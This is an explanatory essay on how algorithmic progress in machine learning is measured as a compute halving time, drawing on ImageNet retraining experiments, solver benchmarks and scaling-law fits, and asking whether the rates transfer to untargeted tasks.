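# Measuring algorithmic progress from benchmark efficiency gains, and whether the trend holds for tasks nobody optimises for

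## What algorithmic progress is and how a halving time is calculated

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in training methods that lets a system reach the same performance with less computation. These methods include the system's architecture (how its parts connect), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the system during training), and the selection and use of data. Faster chips, and more of them, also lead to better systems but don't count as algorithmic progress. Researchers usually state the rate of algorithmic progress as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half.

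Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by how much computation they need. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives the example of sorting a list of n items. Quicksort takes on average a number of steps proportional to n log n, while many other methods take a number proportional to n². For a million items, that is roughly twenty million steps against a trillion, a difference that can be worked out on paper. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) points out that nobody can generally say in advance how many training steps a neural network needs to reach a given performance. Researchers therefore count the steps by training the networks themselves or collecting results from people who have.

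Their counts come from well-known tests on which many research groups compete. Forecasters want the rate for other tasks, often training an AI system far more capable than any that exists, for which there is no test or competition. The question here is whether the rate also holds for those tasks, and answering it requires a few definitions.

### Counting the computation

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work consists of adding and multiplying floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for numbers that are not whole. One such operation is a FLOP, and training computation, or "compute", is the total number of FLOP in a training run. This total is easily confused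 with FLOP per second, which is abbreviated FLOPS and measures speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats the total as a stock and the speed as a flow: a machine that performs one petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day.

The total does not require a meter on the chips. For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the FLOP per training image by the number of images and by the number of passes through them. For language models the common approximation, which appears in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), is

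C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in training. The six stands for the operations that each parameter takes part in per token, two to produce the output and four to work out the correction. A model with a billion parameters and twenty billion training tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest runs have now probably passed 10^26, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*.

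These are estimates, and they can differ even for famous systems. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks, took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train according to Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset. A table from OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did their work, gives 3.1 teraFLOP/s-days, or about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Such differences matter less when one team counts every model's compute by the same rule.

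A benchmark is a test with a fixed scoring method. In ImageNet, the benchmark used for AlexNet, a system labels photographs. Its "top-5 accuracy" is the share of photographs for which the right label is among its five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown put AlexNet's top-5 accuracy at 79.1%. A score like this is called a performance threshold when researchers compare older and newer methods at that same score.

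A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data and training computation. In the simplest version, the error is L = A × C^(−a), where C is the training computation and A and a are constants that researchers fit to experiments with one method. Bengio and colleagues report that tenfold increases in computation have brought predictable improvements across six orders of magnitude of model size. They warn that these regularities are empirical and may break down beyond the range of past experience. Researchers measuring algorithmic progress can use a scaling law to estimate how far an old method would have to grow to match a new one, without paying for the training run.

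### Methods, hardware and money

A developer's training computation is its budget multiplied by the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has exactly this structure. Investment and hardware price-performance together give "physical FLOP", and an adjustment for better methods turns that into "effective FLOP". So there are three factors:

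effective FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar × gain from methods

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware price-performance improves by about 1.3 times a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training computation for the most compute-intensive models grows by about 5 times a year. Dividing 5 by 1.3 leaves growth of nearly 4 times a year that better price-performance cannot explain. This growth must come mostly from bigger budgets, along with longer runs and fuller use of the chips.

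A fall in the price of training is easily mistaken for algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown describe a contest to train a network to 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as cheaply as possible. In less than a year, the price fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold, over about four years. The drop in price also reflected better chips, cheaper cloud services and less idle hardware, so it greatly overstates how much methods improved.

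Of the three factors, methods are the hardest to observe. Chips have specifications and prices, and outsiders can often reconstruct a training run from the size of the model and its data, but methods have no natural unit. Research papers mostly report higher scores, and Hernandez and Brown complain that the papers seldom separate gains due to better ideas from gains due to more computation. Scores are also poor units because the same gain in points can remove very different shares of the errors. A rise from 89% to 94% removes a little under half of them, while a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% removes almost all.

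Separating the effect of a new method from the effect of more computation requires running the old method on the new compute budget, which researchers rarely do. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho notes that the public record does not show what a tenfold larger GPT-4, built with the techniques of its day, could have done. Researchers therefore often attribute to methods whatever progress remains after they account for computation, and this remainder includes the effect of anything they missed. Ho suspects that most of this remainder is better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer. The term still fits the definition above, which counts the use of data among the methods, but it does not imply a steady stream of new algorithms.

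### From a fixed score to a halving time

To avoid the problem of units, researchers fix one score and measure how little computation a system needs to reach it, rather than how much scores have improved. The trend tracks the least computation that has sufficed up to each date, so a model that needs more than the current record does not affect it, even if that model can reach higher scores.

Suppose the record falls at a steady rate. If C₀ is the computation at the start and h the halving time, then after a time t the requirement is

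C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Over a whole period T, the total gain G is the old requirement divided by the new one, so G = 2^(T/h). Taking logarithms to base 2 and rearranging gives

h = T / log₂ G

or, in words, the elapsed time divided by the number of halvings. A 32-fold fall over five years is five halvings in sixty months, hence a halving time of twelve months. Hernandez and Brown's best-known result, a 44-fold fall over seven years at AlexNet's score on ImageNet, comes to 15.4 months by this formula; they state it as 16.

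Two end points are weak evidence of a trend. With more records, an analyst can plot the logarithm of the computation against the date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the halving time. Estimates over short periods can still mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training computation. The formula then gives a halving time of thirteen days, or a gain of more than 200 million times a year. Epoch AI treats such cases as dubious outliers, surely rightly, because the two models came from different companies and the month between them is very weak evidence of how fast anyone's methods improved.

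A halving time of h months converts to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). Some authors prefer log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, which is about 8.3/h.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Log points per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.04 | about 33,000 times |
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 0.52 | about 180 times |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 0.35 | 32 times |
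| 36 months | 1.3 times | 0.23 | about 10 times |

The last column matters most to forecasters. Over a decade, a halving time of 8 months produces an efficiency gain about 180 times as large as a halving time of 16 months does, even though the two can look similar.

Percentages can also be ambiguous. Erdil and Besiroglu convert a 16-month halving time into efficiency growth of about 68% a year, but the computation needed for the fixed score falls by about 41% a year, since 1/1.68 is 0.59. Log points avoid this ambiguity, and they can be added where growth factors would have to be multiplied. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses them to put estimates from different fields on one scale, so that a halving time of 8.4 months for language models becomes 0.99 a year and one of 9 months for image classification becomes 0.92.

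### Effective compute

OpenAI compares computation to money under changing prices. A dollar bought less in 2019 than in 2012, whereas a FLOP could achieve more because methods had improved. Effective compute accounts for this change by multiplying physical training computation by the algorithmic efficiency gained since a base year.

A more efficient method shifts the scaling curve that relates error to compute. If the old method's error with C FLOP is A × C^(−a), a method that is g times as efficient has an error of A × (gC)^(−a). The factor g is called the compute-equivalent gain, because the old method would need g times as much compute to match the new one. This assumes that g is the same for small and large runs. If it isn't, the measured gain depends on how much compute the runs use.

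Gains from methods and hardware multiply, because better methods reduce the number of FLOP needed and better hardware reduces the price of each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 3 times a year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) to train in 2022 would require a ninth as many, or about 1,100, two years later. If the price of each FLOP also falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, or about 1.7 over the two years, the same training result costs about a fifteenth as much. A developer with the same budget then has about 15 times the effective compute, and one that triples its budget has about 46 times.

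Hernandez and Brown made the same kind of calculation for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in computation by the 25-fold improvement in efficiency on ImageNet over the period, and estimated a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. This applied a gain measured on labelling photographs to other tasks, since by 2018 the largest experiments were in areas such as game playing. Hernandez and Brown call the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper. They argue that 25 is probably too low, partly because they had seen faster gains in translation, but they concede that some algorithmic progress is specific to its domain.

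### Targeted and untargeted tasks

A targeted benchmark is a well-defined test that many researchers directly try to improve on. ImageNet in the 2010s is the standard example. An untargeted task is one that nobody directly optimises for, so it benefits only from methods developed for something else. The transfer ratio is the rate of efficiency progress on the untargeted task divided by the rate on the targeted benchmark. If the benchmark has a halving time of 16 months and the transfer ratio is one half, the untargeted task has a halving time of 32 months, and its efficiency improves about 13-fold over ten years instead of about 180-fold.

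The measurement does not determine this ratio. Hernandez and Brown measured only tasks that had received heavy investment and on which the field agreed progress had been large. They expected similar rates of progress on similar tasks. They said the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, including "certain reasoning tasks", and called this an open question. Bengio and colleagues are similarly uncertain how far improvements in capability will extend to domains where training data is scarcer and performance is hard to assess.

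Forecasters have to assume a value for the ratio. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, needs a rate of algorithmic progress for a training task that no one has yet attempted. She set that rate below the measured one, partly because the task is untried.

Untargeted tasks can also become targeted. AI companies now train their models in reinforcement learning environments, where a model attempts tasks and a program rewards success. Barber and Denain, in a January 2026 article for Epoch AI, cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year. This kind of training can turn a neglected task into a targeted one within months, and a good public test for a neglected task gives developers a reason to start. Whether a task counts as untargeted therefore depends on the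 date. If developers began targeting a task in 2024, its rate of progress from 2020 to 2026 is an average of the periods before and after the change. If targeting sped up progress, that average is too high for tasks that are still neglected.

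## Training old and new models to the same score

ImageNet results from the 2010s show how fast methods improve on a targeted benchmark. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown retrained the decade's published image classifiers and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. Their rate is now mainly of historical interest, since later estimates, such as those Tadepalli lists, are faster. The experiment is still worth following in detail because they ran the old model and nearly all the new ones, whereas most later work infers what an old method would have done.

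### How the retraining worked

Hernandez and Brown set their threshold, "AlexNet level", at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of a modern re-implementation of AlexNet. The original AlexNet paper reports 83.0%, but they could not tell whether AlexNet's developers had scored it in the same way.

For most of the newer models, they used the example code that comes with PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, and kept nearly all of its suggested settings. They planned each run for 90 epochs, or passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and recorded how many epochs each model took to match AlexNet's score.

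AlexNet itself uses 0.77 billion FLOP per image and took all 90 epochs, so multiplying FLOP per image, images and epochs gives 8.9 × 10^16 FLOP. The published total is three times as large, at 2.7 × 10^17. The 0.77 billion presumably covers only the work of producing a label, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much again. Every model's total contains the same factor of three, so it doesn't affect the comparison. (The paper's appendix labels the totals as teraFLOP/s-days, but the numbers only make sense in units of 10^15 FLOP.)

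The figures for EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient model, came from its developers rather than from the retraining. One of them ran an extra experiment for this purpose, shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the program makes only small adjustments, from five epochs to one.

### The 44-fold fall

Six of the sixteen models held the record for the least computation at some point. The dates here are those that OpenAI lists.

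| Model | Date | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP per image | Total, in 10^15 FLOP | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
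| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The total gain is the gain from fewer epochs (passes through the training images) multiplied by the gain from less compute per epoch, and the balance between the two varies widely across models. GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but needs 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet v2 learns more slowly than GoogLeNet but needs less compute in total because it uses so little per image. EfficientNet-b0 needs four epochs and uses half as much compute per image as AlexNet.

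The models that never held the record show that a model can be more accurate than its predecessors, or much smaller, and still need a lot of compute to train to a given score. VGG-11 ends up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needs 368 × 10^15 FLOP to reach AlexNet's score, well over AlexNet's own total. ResNet-50 has a final accuracy of nearly 93%, but needs about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's score. SqueezeNet's developers advertised AlexNet-level accuracy with 50 times fewer parameters, but their network takes 53 epochs to get there and reduces training compute by only a factor of 3.6.

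Hernandez and Brown state a halving time of 16 months, but the end points give 15.4 months, and they do not explain the difference. They may have fitted a least-squares line through the logarithms of the six records, which gives 15.8 months.

Progress was uneven. The record fell 4.3-fold in the 27 months to GoogLeNet, a halving time of 13 months. Over the next 31 months it fell only 2.6-fold, a halving time of 23 months, and then it nearly halved again in the eleven weeks between MobileNet and ShuffleNet. Data ending in early 2017 would have suggested that progress was slowing. The 16-month halving time is therefore an average over a few irregular jumps, and it would be risky to treat it as the rate in any particular year.

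For comparison, Hernandez and Brown calculate that Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. Most of the researchers they spoke to found the 44-fold gain surprisingly high. They also cite a rise in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think growing investment was probably important for keeping up the pace. If so, the halving time was measured while the field's resources were growing fast, and progress might have been slower with flat funding.

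### Which techniques the gain came from

Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques for the efficiency gains, including batch normalisation, residual connections and sparsity. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers to keep them in a similar range during training. Its inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to match Inception, an image classifier, by a factor of 14. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections within a network. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's designers largely credited a sparser version of one common operation.

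Appropriate scaling means choosing a network's depth, width and image resolution to suit the target score. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50 in this way, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less computation. In architecture search, a program tries out many designs. EfficientNet's developers attribute much of its performance to such a search, and EfficientNet-b0 needed 1.8 times less computation than ShuffleNet v2.

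These attributions are much weaker evidence than the 44-fold total. A proper test would remove one technique at a time from a successful model and retrain it. Hernandez and Brown did some of this but relied mostly on indirect evidence, such as claims by the techniques' inventors, who they acknowledge have an incentive to stress novelty. When they removed batch normalisation from a ShuffleNet, they could not get the network to learn at all, so they could not measure how much the technique contributed.

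Multiplying the published gains of individual techniques is a poor way to estimate overall progress. The factors of 14 for batch normalisation, 4.3 for GoogLeNet, 2.1 for scaling and 1.8 for architecture search multiply to about 230, five times the measured gain. Some of the techniques must overlap, or work less well on networks and at scores other than those their inventors tested.

### How much the training settings matter

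The result also depends on when the older model's developers stopped training, which has little to do with the quality of the methods. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained another 0.3 points in the remaining 28. If its developers had stopped at 62 epochs, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of 44-fold, about a third less. The halving time changes less, from 15.4 to 17.1 months, because the difference is spread over about five halvings.

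EfficientNet-b0's total is calculated from a count of four epochs. With five epochs, the overall gain would be 35-fold and the halving time about 16 months. With three, the gain would be 59-fold and the halving time about 14 months, so the halving time again changes only modestly.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's adjustments to the parameters, has a larger effect. Large adjustments improve the model quickly early on, but they keep overshooting the best values, so accuracy often jumps when the rate drops and the parameters can settle. PyTorch's standard recipe cuts the rate tenfold after every 30 epochs, and many of the newer models therefore matched AlexNet at epoch 31, directly after the first cut. Up to then, Hernandez and Brown had been measuring the timing of the cut, which is the same for every model, and hardly the speed at which each model learns.

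They replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. If a model takes 31 epochs with the stepped schedule and 8 with the smooth one, its measured efficiency rises almost fourfold with no change to its architecture. An error of that size at the end of the series would change the estimated halving time, to 19 months if the final gain were 22 instead of 44, and to 24 months if it were 11.

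Developers tune a model for its accuracy at the end of training. The developer of a ResNet-50 wants 93% after 90 epochs and doesn't care whether the network passes 79% in the eighth epoch or the thirty-first. Keeping the learning rate high for a long time may help the final accuracy and still hold accuracy down in the early epochs. AlexNet's developers tuned it for the score that became the threshold. The experiment therefore compares the end of AlexNet's training with the early part of every other model's, which puts the newer models at a disadvantage.

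Hernandez and Brown conclude that their figure of 44 could be too low. Tuning the newer models for AlexNet's score could only raise it, and they understand that the AlexNet code they used starts from better initial parameter values than the original did. They also leave out savings from lower-precision arithmetic. These reasons are reasonable, but their own 62-epoch calculation suggests that 44 could be too high. So does the special treatment of AlexNet's learning rate, since a smoother schedule might have brought the old network to 79.1% sooner too.

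The training totals also count only the final run. Architecture search requires training many candidate networks first, and EfficientNet-b0's total excludes that compute. It also misses savings from improvements that reduce the compute needed for development, such as those that let a network train well under a wide range of settings. The final run is the right measure for someone retraining a known model, but a forecaster estimating the compute needed to develop a new one also needs to count the experiments. The compute for those could have fallen by more or less than 44-fold.

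### ResNet-50, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown collected a few other cases, mostly by working from published figures.

| Task | Older and newer system | Gain | Period | Stated halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at 92.9% | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b1 | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| The same, at a higher score | GNMT, Transformer | 9 times | 1 year | 4 months |
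| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

Measuring progress at ResNet-50's accuracy tests whether the rate depends on the score. The halving time there was 17 months, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy, which surprised Hernandez and Brown. But the figures behind the 17 months are inconsistent. A tenfold gain in four years gives a halving time of about 14 months. OpenAI also lists the two computations as 17 and 0.75 teraFLOP/s-days, a ratio of 23 instead of 10, which with OpenAI's dates gives a halving time of about a year. The results suggest that progress was no slower at ResNet-50's accuracy than at AlexNet's, but they can't support a figure as exact as 17 months.

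The translation gains are much larger. Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller version of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, took 3.3 × 10^18 in total and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through its run, according to its developers. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by a fifth of 3.3 × 10^18 gives a 61-fold gain in efficiency. Both translation cases end with the Transformer, so they reflect one unusually good architecture and aren't two independent observations of a steady rate. OpenAI's list describes the Seq2Seq entry as an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, so part of the gain may come from needing only one network.

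In Go, AlphaZero's full training run took 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so it reached the same level with 8 times less computation. The Dota comparison is less clean because OpenAI trained the original system for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks, and some of the computation went into adapting to those changes. The rerun had to learn only the final version of the game. Hernandez and Brown treat both cases separately from vision and translation because they cover short periods and mostly reflect one research group's work. They add that a further gain of only 3-fold in Go and 5-fold in Dota over five years would be enough to make the long-run rate faster than in vision. That is a fair argument against dismissing the cases, but it assumes progress that nobody had yet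 observed.

The computation needed for inference, which means running a finished model, fell at a similar pace. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image after five years, a halving time of about 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer after three and a half years, a halving time of about 13 months. Hernandez and Brown take this as a sign that training and inference efficiency may improve at somewhat similar rates, though they had far fewer data points for inference.

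OpenAI planned to keep these records up to date and invited outsiders to submit better ones. When an indexing service last checked the public list, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), in January 2025, the list had not changed since 1 June 2020. The series therefore effectively ends with EfficientNet in 2019.

### The precedent from optimisation software

Hernandez and Brown had a precedent for their measurement in mixed-integer programming software. Solving a mixed-integer program means finding the cheapest or most profitable plan under linear constraints, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers. One early use, mentioned in Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), was choosing which British coal mines to close. A mine is either open or shut, and such yes-or-no choices can make the problems extremely slow to solve.

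In late 2007 Bixby tested twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, from version 1.2, released in 1991, to version 11. He ran each version on 1,892 problems from academia and industry, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per problem. He compared each version with the next by taking the geometric mean of the ratios of their solving times on every problem that at least one of the two had solved. Multiplying these means gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times. A newer solver, Gurobi, started out about as fast as CPLEX 11, and tests of it added a further factor of 16.2.

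The product is about 470,000, which Hernandez and Brown round to 500,000 in the title of their chart. They find that speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years, while Moore's Law gave a gain of about 1,500 times. They call the trend surprisingly consistent and attribute this partly to averaging over many problems of different difficulty. Progress was less even from version to version. Bixby reports a speed-up of more than 10 times from a single release in 1998, when CPLEX's developers set out to add about thirty years of theoretical ideas that commercial solvers had ignored, so much of the progress measured that year came from earlier theoretical work.

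Hernandez and Brown disclose a conflict of interest. They describe Bixby, who designed the benchmark and did the analysis, as the chief executive of Gurobi, with an incentive to show large gains. He ran the CPLEX tests before Gurobi released its first solver in 2009, so the conflict is clearest for the factor of 16.2, which the company measured on its own product. A solver that failed to finish within the time limit counted as having taken 30,000 seconds, however long it would have needed. This makes the older versions, which failed more often, look faster than they were, so Hernandez and Brown regard the estimate as conservative.

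That conclusion would be safer if Bixby had compared the oldest version directly with the newest. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct comparison of CPLEX 1.2 and 11.0 by the optimisation researcher Andrea Lodi, which found an average speed-up of 67.9 times on 1,734 problems. Over sixteen years, that is a halving time of about 32 months, compared with 13 months for Bixby's speed-up of 29,000 times between the same two versions.

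Much of the gap probably comes from how the two methods treat problems that the old version could not solve. In a direct comparison, a problem that the new version solves in 100 seconds counts as a 300-fold gain at most, even if the old version would have run for a century. This makes 67.9 too low. Bixby's chain of comparisons largely avoids this limit, but each step omits the problems that neither version could solve. His product therefore in effect credits hard problems with early gains that he measured only on easier ones, and he rightly calls it a "projected" improvement. The 13-month figure is much less certain than the length and smoothness of the series suggest.

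Koch and colleagues, one of whom works for a company that sells a competing solver, later checked the period from about 2001 to 2020. For each problem, they compared the best old solver with the best new one on the same hardware. On problems that both could solve within a day, the new solvers were about 50 times faster. This is equivalent to a gain of 22% a year, with solving time halving about every three and a half years. When they included problems that the old solvers could not finish, the measured speedup rose from 37 times with a one-hour limit to 335 times with a 24-hour limit. Adding a penalty for unsolved problems, which is common in such comparisons, could raise it above 8,000 times.

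They consider it sounder to report the factor of 50 and, separately, how many problems have become solvable at all. Of 240 problems in a standard collection from 2017, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on a modern computer, while the new ones solved those in 104 seconds on average. Hernandez and Brown's experiment has no such unsolved cases, because they start counting from a score that AlexNet had already reached. For the same reason, it leaves out the progress that first made that score possible.

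## Estimating progress from published results with scaling laws

Retraining old models is slow and requires working code for each one. The main alternative is to collect the published scores of many models, along with each model's date and training compute, and fit a scaling law in which methods improve over time. This method covers many more models than Hernandez and Brown could retrain. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 16 months, while scaling-law estimates are about 9 months for image classification and about 8 months for language models. The method also depends on assumptions that retraining avoids, and some of them are doubtful.

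### Adding the date to a scaling law

To allow for better methods, researchers replace training compute C in the simplest scaling law with effective compute, C × A(t), where the efficiency A(t) grows with the date t:

L = K × (C × A(t))^(−a), with A(t) = e^(g(t − t₀))

L is the error, K and a are constants, t₀ is the base year, and g is the growth of efficiency in log points per year. Efficiency doubles after ln 2 / g years, which is therefore the halving time. Taking logarithms gives a formula that an ordinary regression can fit:

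ln L = ln K − a ln C − b(t − t₀), where b = a × g

The regression uses only each model's score, date and compute total. It estimates a from how the error changes with compute and b from how the error changes with the date, and g is b divided by a.

Suppose four language models have these (invented) errors:

| | 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 methods | 4.00 | 3.18 |
| 2018 methods | 3.42 | 2.72 |

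Only compute changes along the top row, where a hundredfold increase cuts the error from 4.00 to 3.18, so a = ln(4.00/3.18) / ln 100, or about 0.050. Only the date changes down the left column, where the error falls from 4.00 to 3.42 in three years, so b = ln(4.00/3.42) / 3, or about 0.052 a year. Dividing b by a gives g = 1.04 a year and a halving time of 0.67 years, or 8 months.

### Image classification

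Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to ImageNet. They extended an existing set of 124 published classifiers, taking at most three models from any paper. They left out re-implementations and any model that involved architecture search, which excludes EfficientNet, the last record-holder in Hernandez and Brown's series. Most papers do not report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from the architecture and training time, or from chip-hours, often assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed.

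Their performance measure was top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a model's single best guess is right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they used S-shaped curves instead of a plain power law:

accuracy = S(c) × S(d), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here c stands for effective compute and d for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the two curves multiply, a shortage of either one holds accuracy down. The fitted equation for compute was

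c = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute ÷ AlexNet's compute)

For AlexNet, the last two terms are zero and S(c) is 0.71. Multiplying this by 0.86, the value from the data curve, gives 61%, close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%. One more year adds 0.159 to c, as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute would, which corresponds to a halving time of 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data (bootstrapping), and their published figure of 9 months is the average of the results. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, equivalent to multiplying compute by between about 10 and 1.4 each year.

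The interval is wide partly because the dataset is small. Erdil and Besiroglu found that quite different sets of coefficients fit it about equally well. To keep the estimates realistic, they added priors that pull the coefficients towards zero unless the data strongly support other values. They also assumed a constant rate of progress and warn that their data cannot show whether it was constant.

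Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies well within this interval, so the two results do not conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu think they found faster progress partly because AlexNet's score is easy to reach by later standards. They also suggest that their approach captures improvements in the software libraries that run networks on chips. Retraining an old model can obscure these improvements because the old model benefits from them too. This second reason is less convincing, because a better library mostly performs the same operations in less time, and both teams count operations. Better libraries could matter only for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from chip-hours, where an assumed 30% utilisation would hide the improvement.

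A new method can save compute, data or both. Erdil and Besiroglu found that methods expanded effective compute by about 1.01 log points a year and effective data by 0.38, though the interval for data runs from −0.47 to 1.34, which includes zero progress. They attribute 4 to 11 times as much of the accuracy gains to compute-saving methods as to data-saving ones. Epoch AI summarises this as compute-saving methods accounting for more than three quarters of algorithmic progress. The distinction matters for forecasts because a method that saves only compute helps little on a task with few examples. But the evidence on data is limited. AlexNet and ResNet-50, for instance, were trained on the same number of photographs, so comparing them can't show the effect of more data.

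### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended the approach to models that predict text. They measured prediction loss (L), which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token at each point in a test text. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is e^L. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

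Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, including 25 that they evaluated themselves. The test texts were Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, and the results spanned 2012 to 2023. About 231 models had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the analysis required. The researchers then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of these.

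Their augmented scaling law treats parameters N and training tokens D separately:

L = E + K₁ / (N × e^(n(t − t₀)))^α + K₂ / (D × e^(d(t − t₀)))^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scaling removes because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. As methods improve, each parameter becomes more effective at rate n and each token at rate d. Since compute is about 6ND, compute efficiency grows at g = n + d, and the halving time is again ln 2 / g.

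Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula. Some let the constants differ between benchmarks, for example, and others let the exponents α and β change over time. They compared the versions by fitting each one to all the models but one, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred version sets E to zero, because the data were too poor to estimate it. It gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the versions gives 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5, which they round in the abstract to 8 months and "around 2 to 22 months".

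The first version of the paper gave the same 8 months with a 95% interval of only 5 to 14 months, based on the preferred formula alone. The same draft gave an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for its ten best formulas together. The later interval of 2 to 22 months is the better guide, because nobody knows which formula is right and several predict about equally well. It excludes little, because 22 months is a gain of about 1.5 times a year and 2 months is a gain of 64 times. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end.

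The preferred formula attributes nearly all the progress to the data term. The published coefficients imply that n is about −0.01 and d about 1.27, which would mean that methods became far better at using tokens and no better at using parameters. This split should not be taken literally, because a higher estimate for parameters comes with a lower one for data, and the fit determines their sum much better than either part. The formula also cannot separate better use of data from better data. A developer who filters out junk web pages gets a lower loss from the same number of tokens, and the regression counts that as an improvement in methods.

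Most checks changed the central estimate only modestly. In the first version, adding an irreducible loss gave 8.8 months, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gave 8.1 months. The definition of training data mattered more. When Ho and colleagues counted every token a model processed, including repeats, the estimate was 3.5 months if they dropped models with an unknown number of passes and 9.1 months if they assumed a single pass for those models.

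Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, as Hernandez and Brown had done, but used published results. Among models that roughly matched Megatron-LM, a 2019 language model, the compute required halved every 11.7 months. Among those that matched ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. Both rates are slower than the central estimate but inside the wide interval. Each rate depends on only a handful of models, so Ho and colleagues give them little weight.

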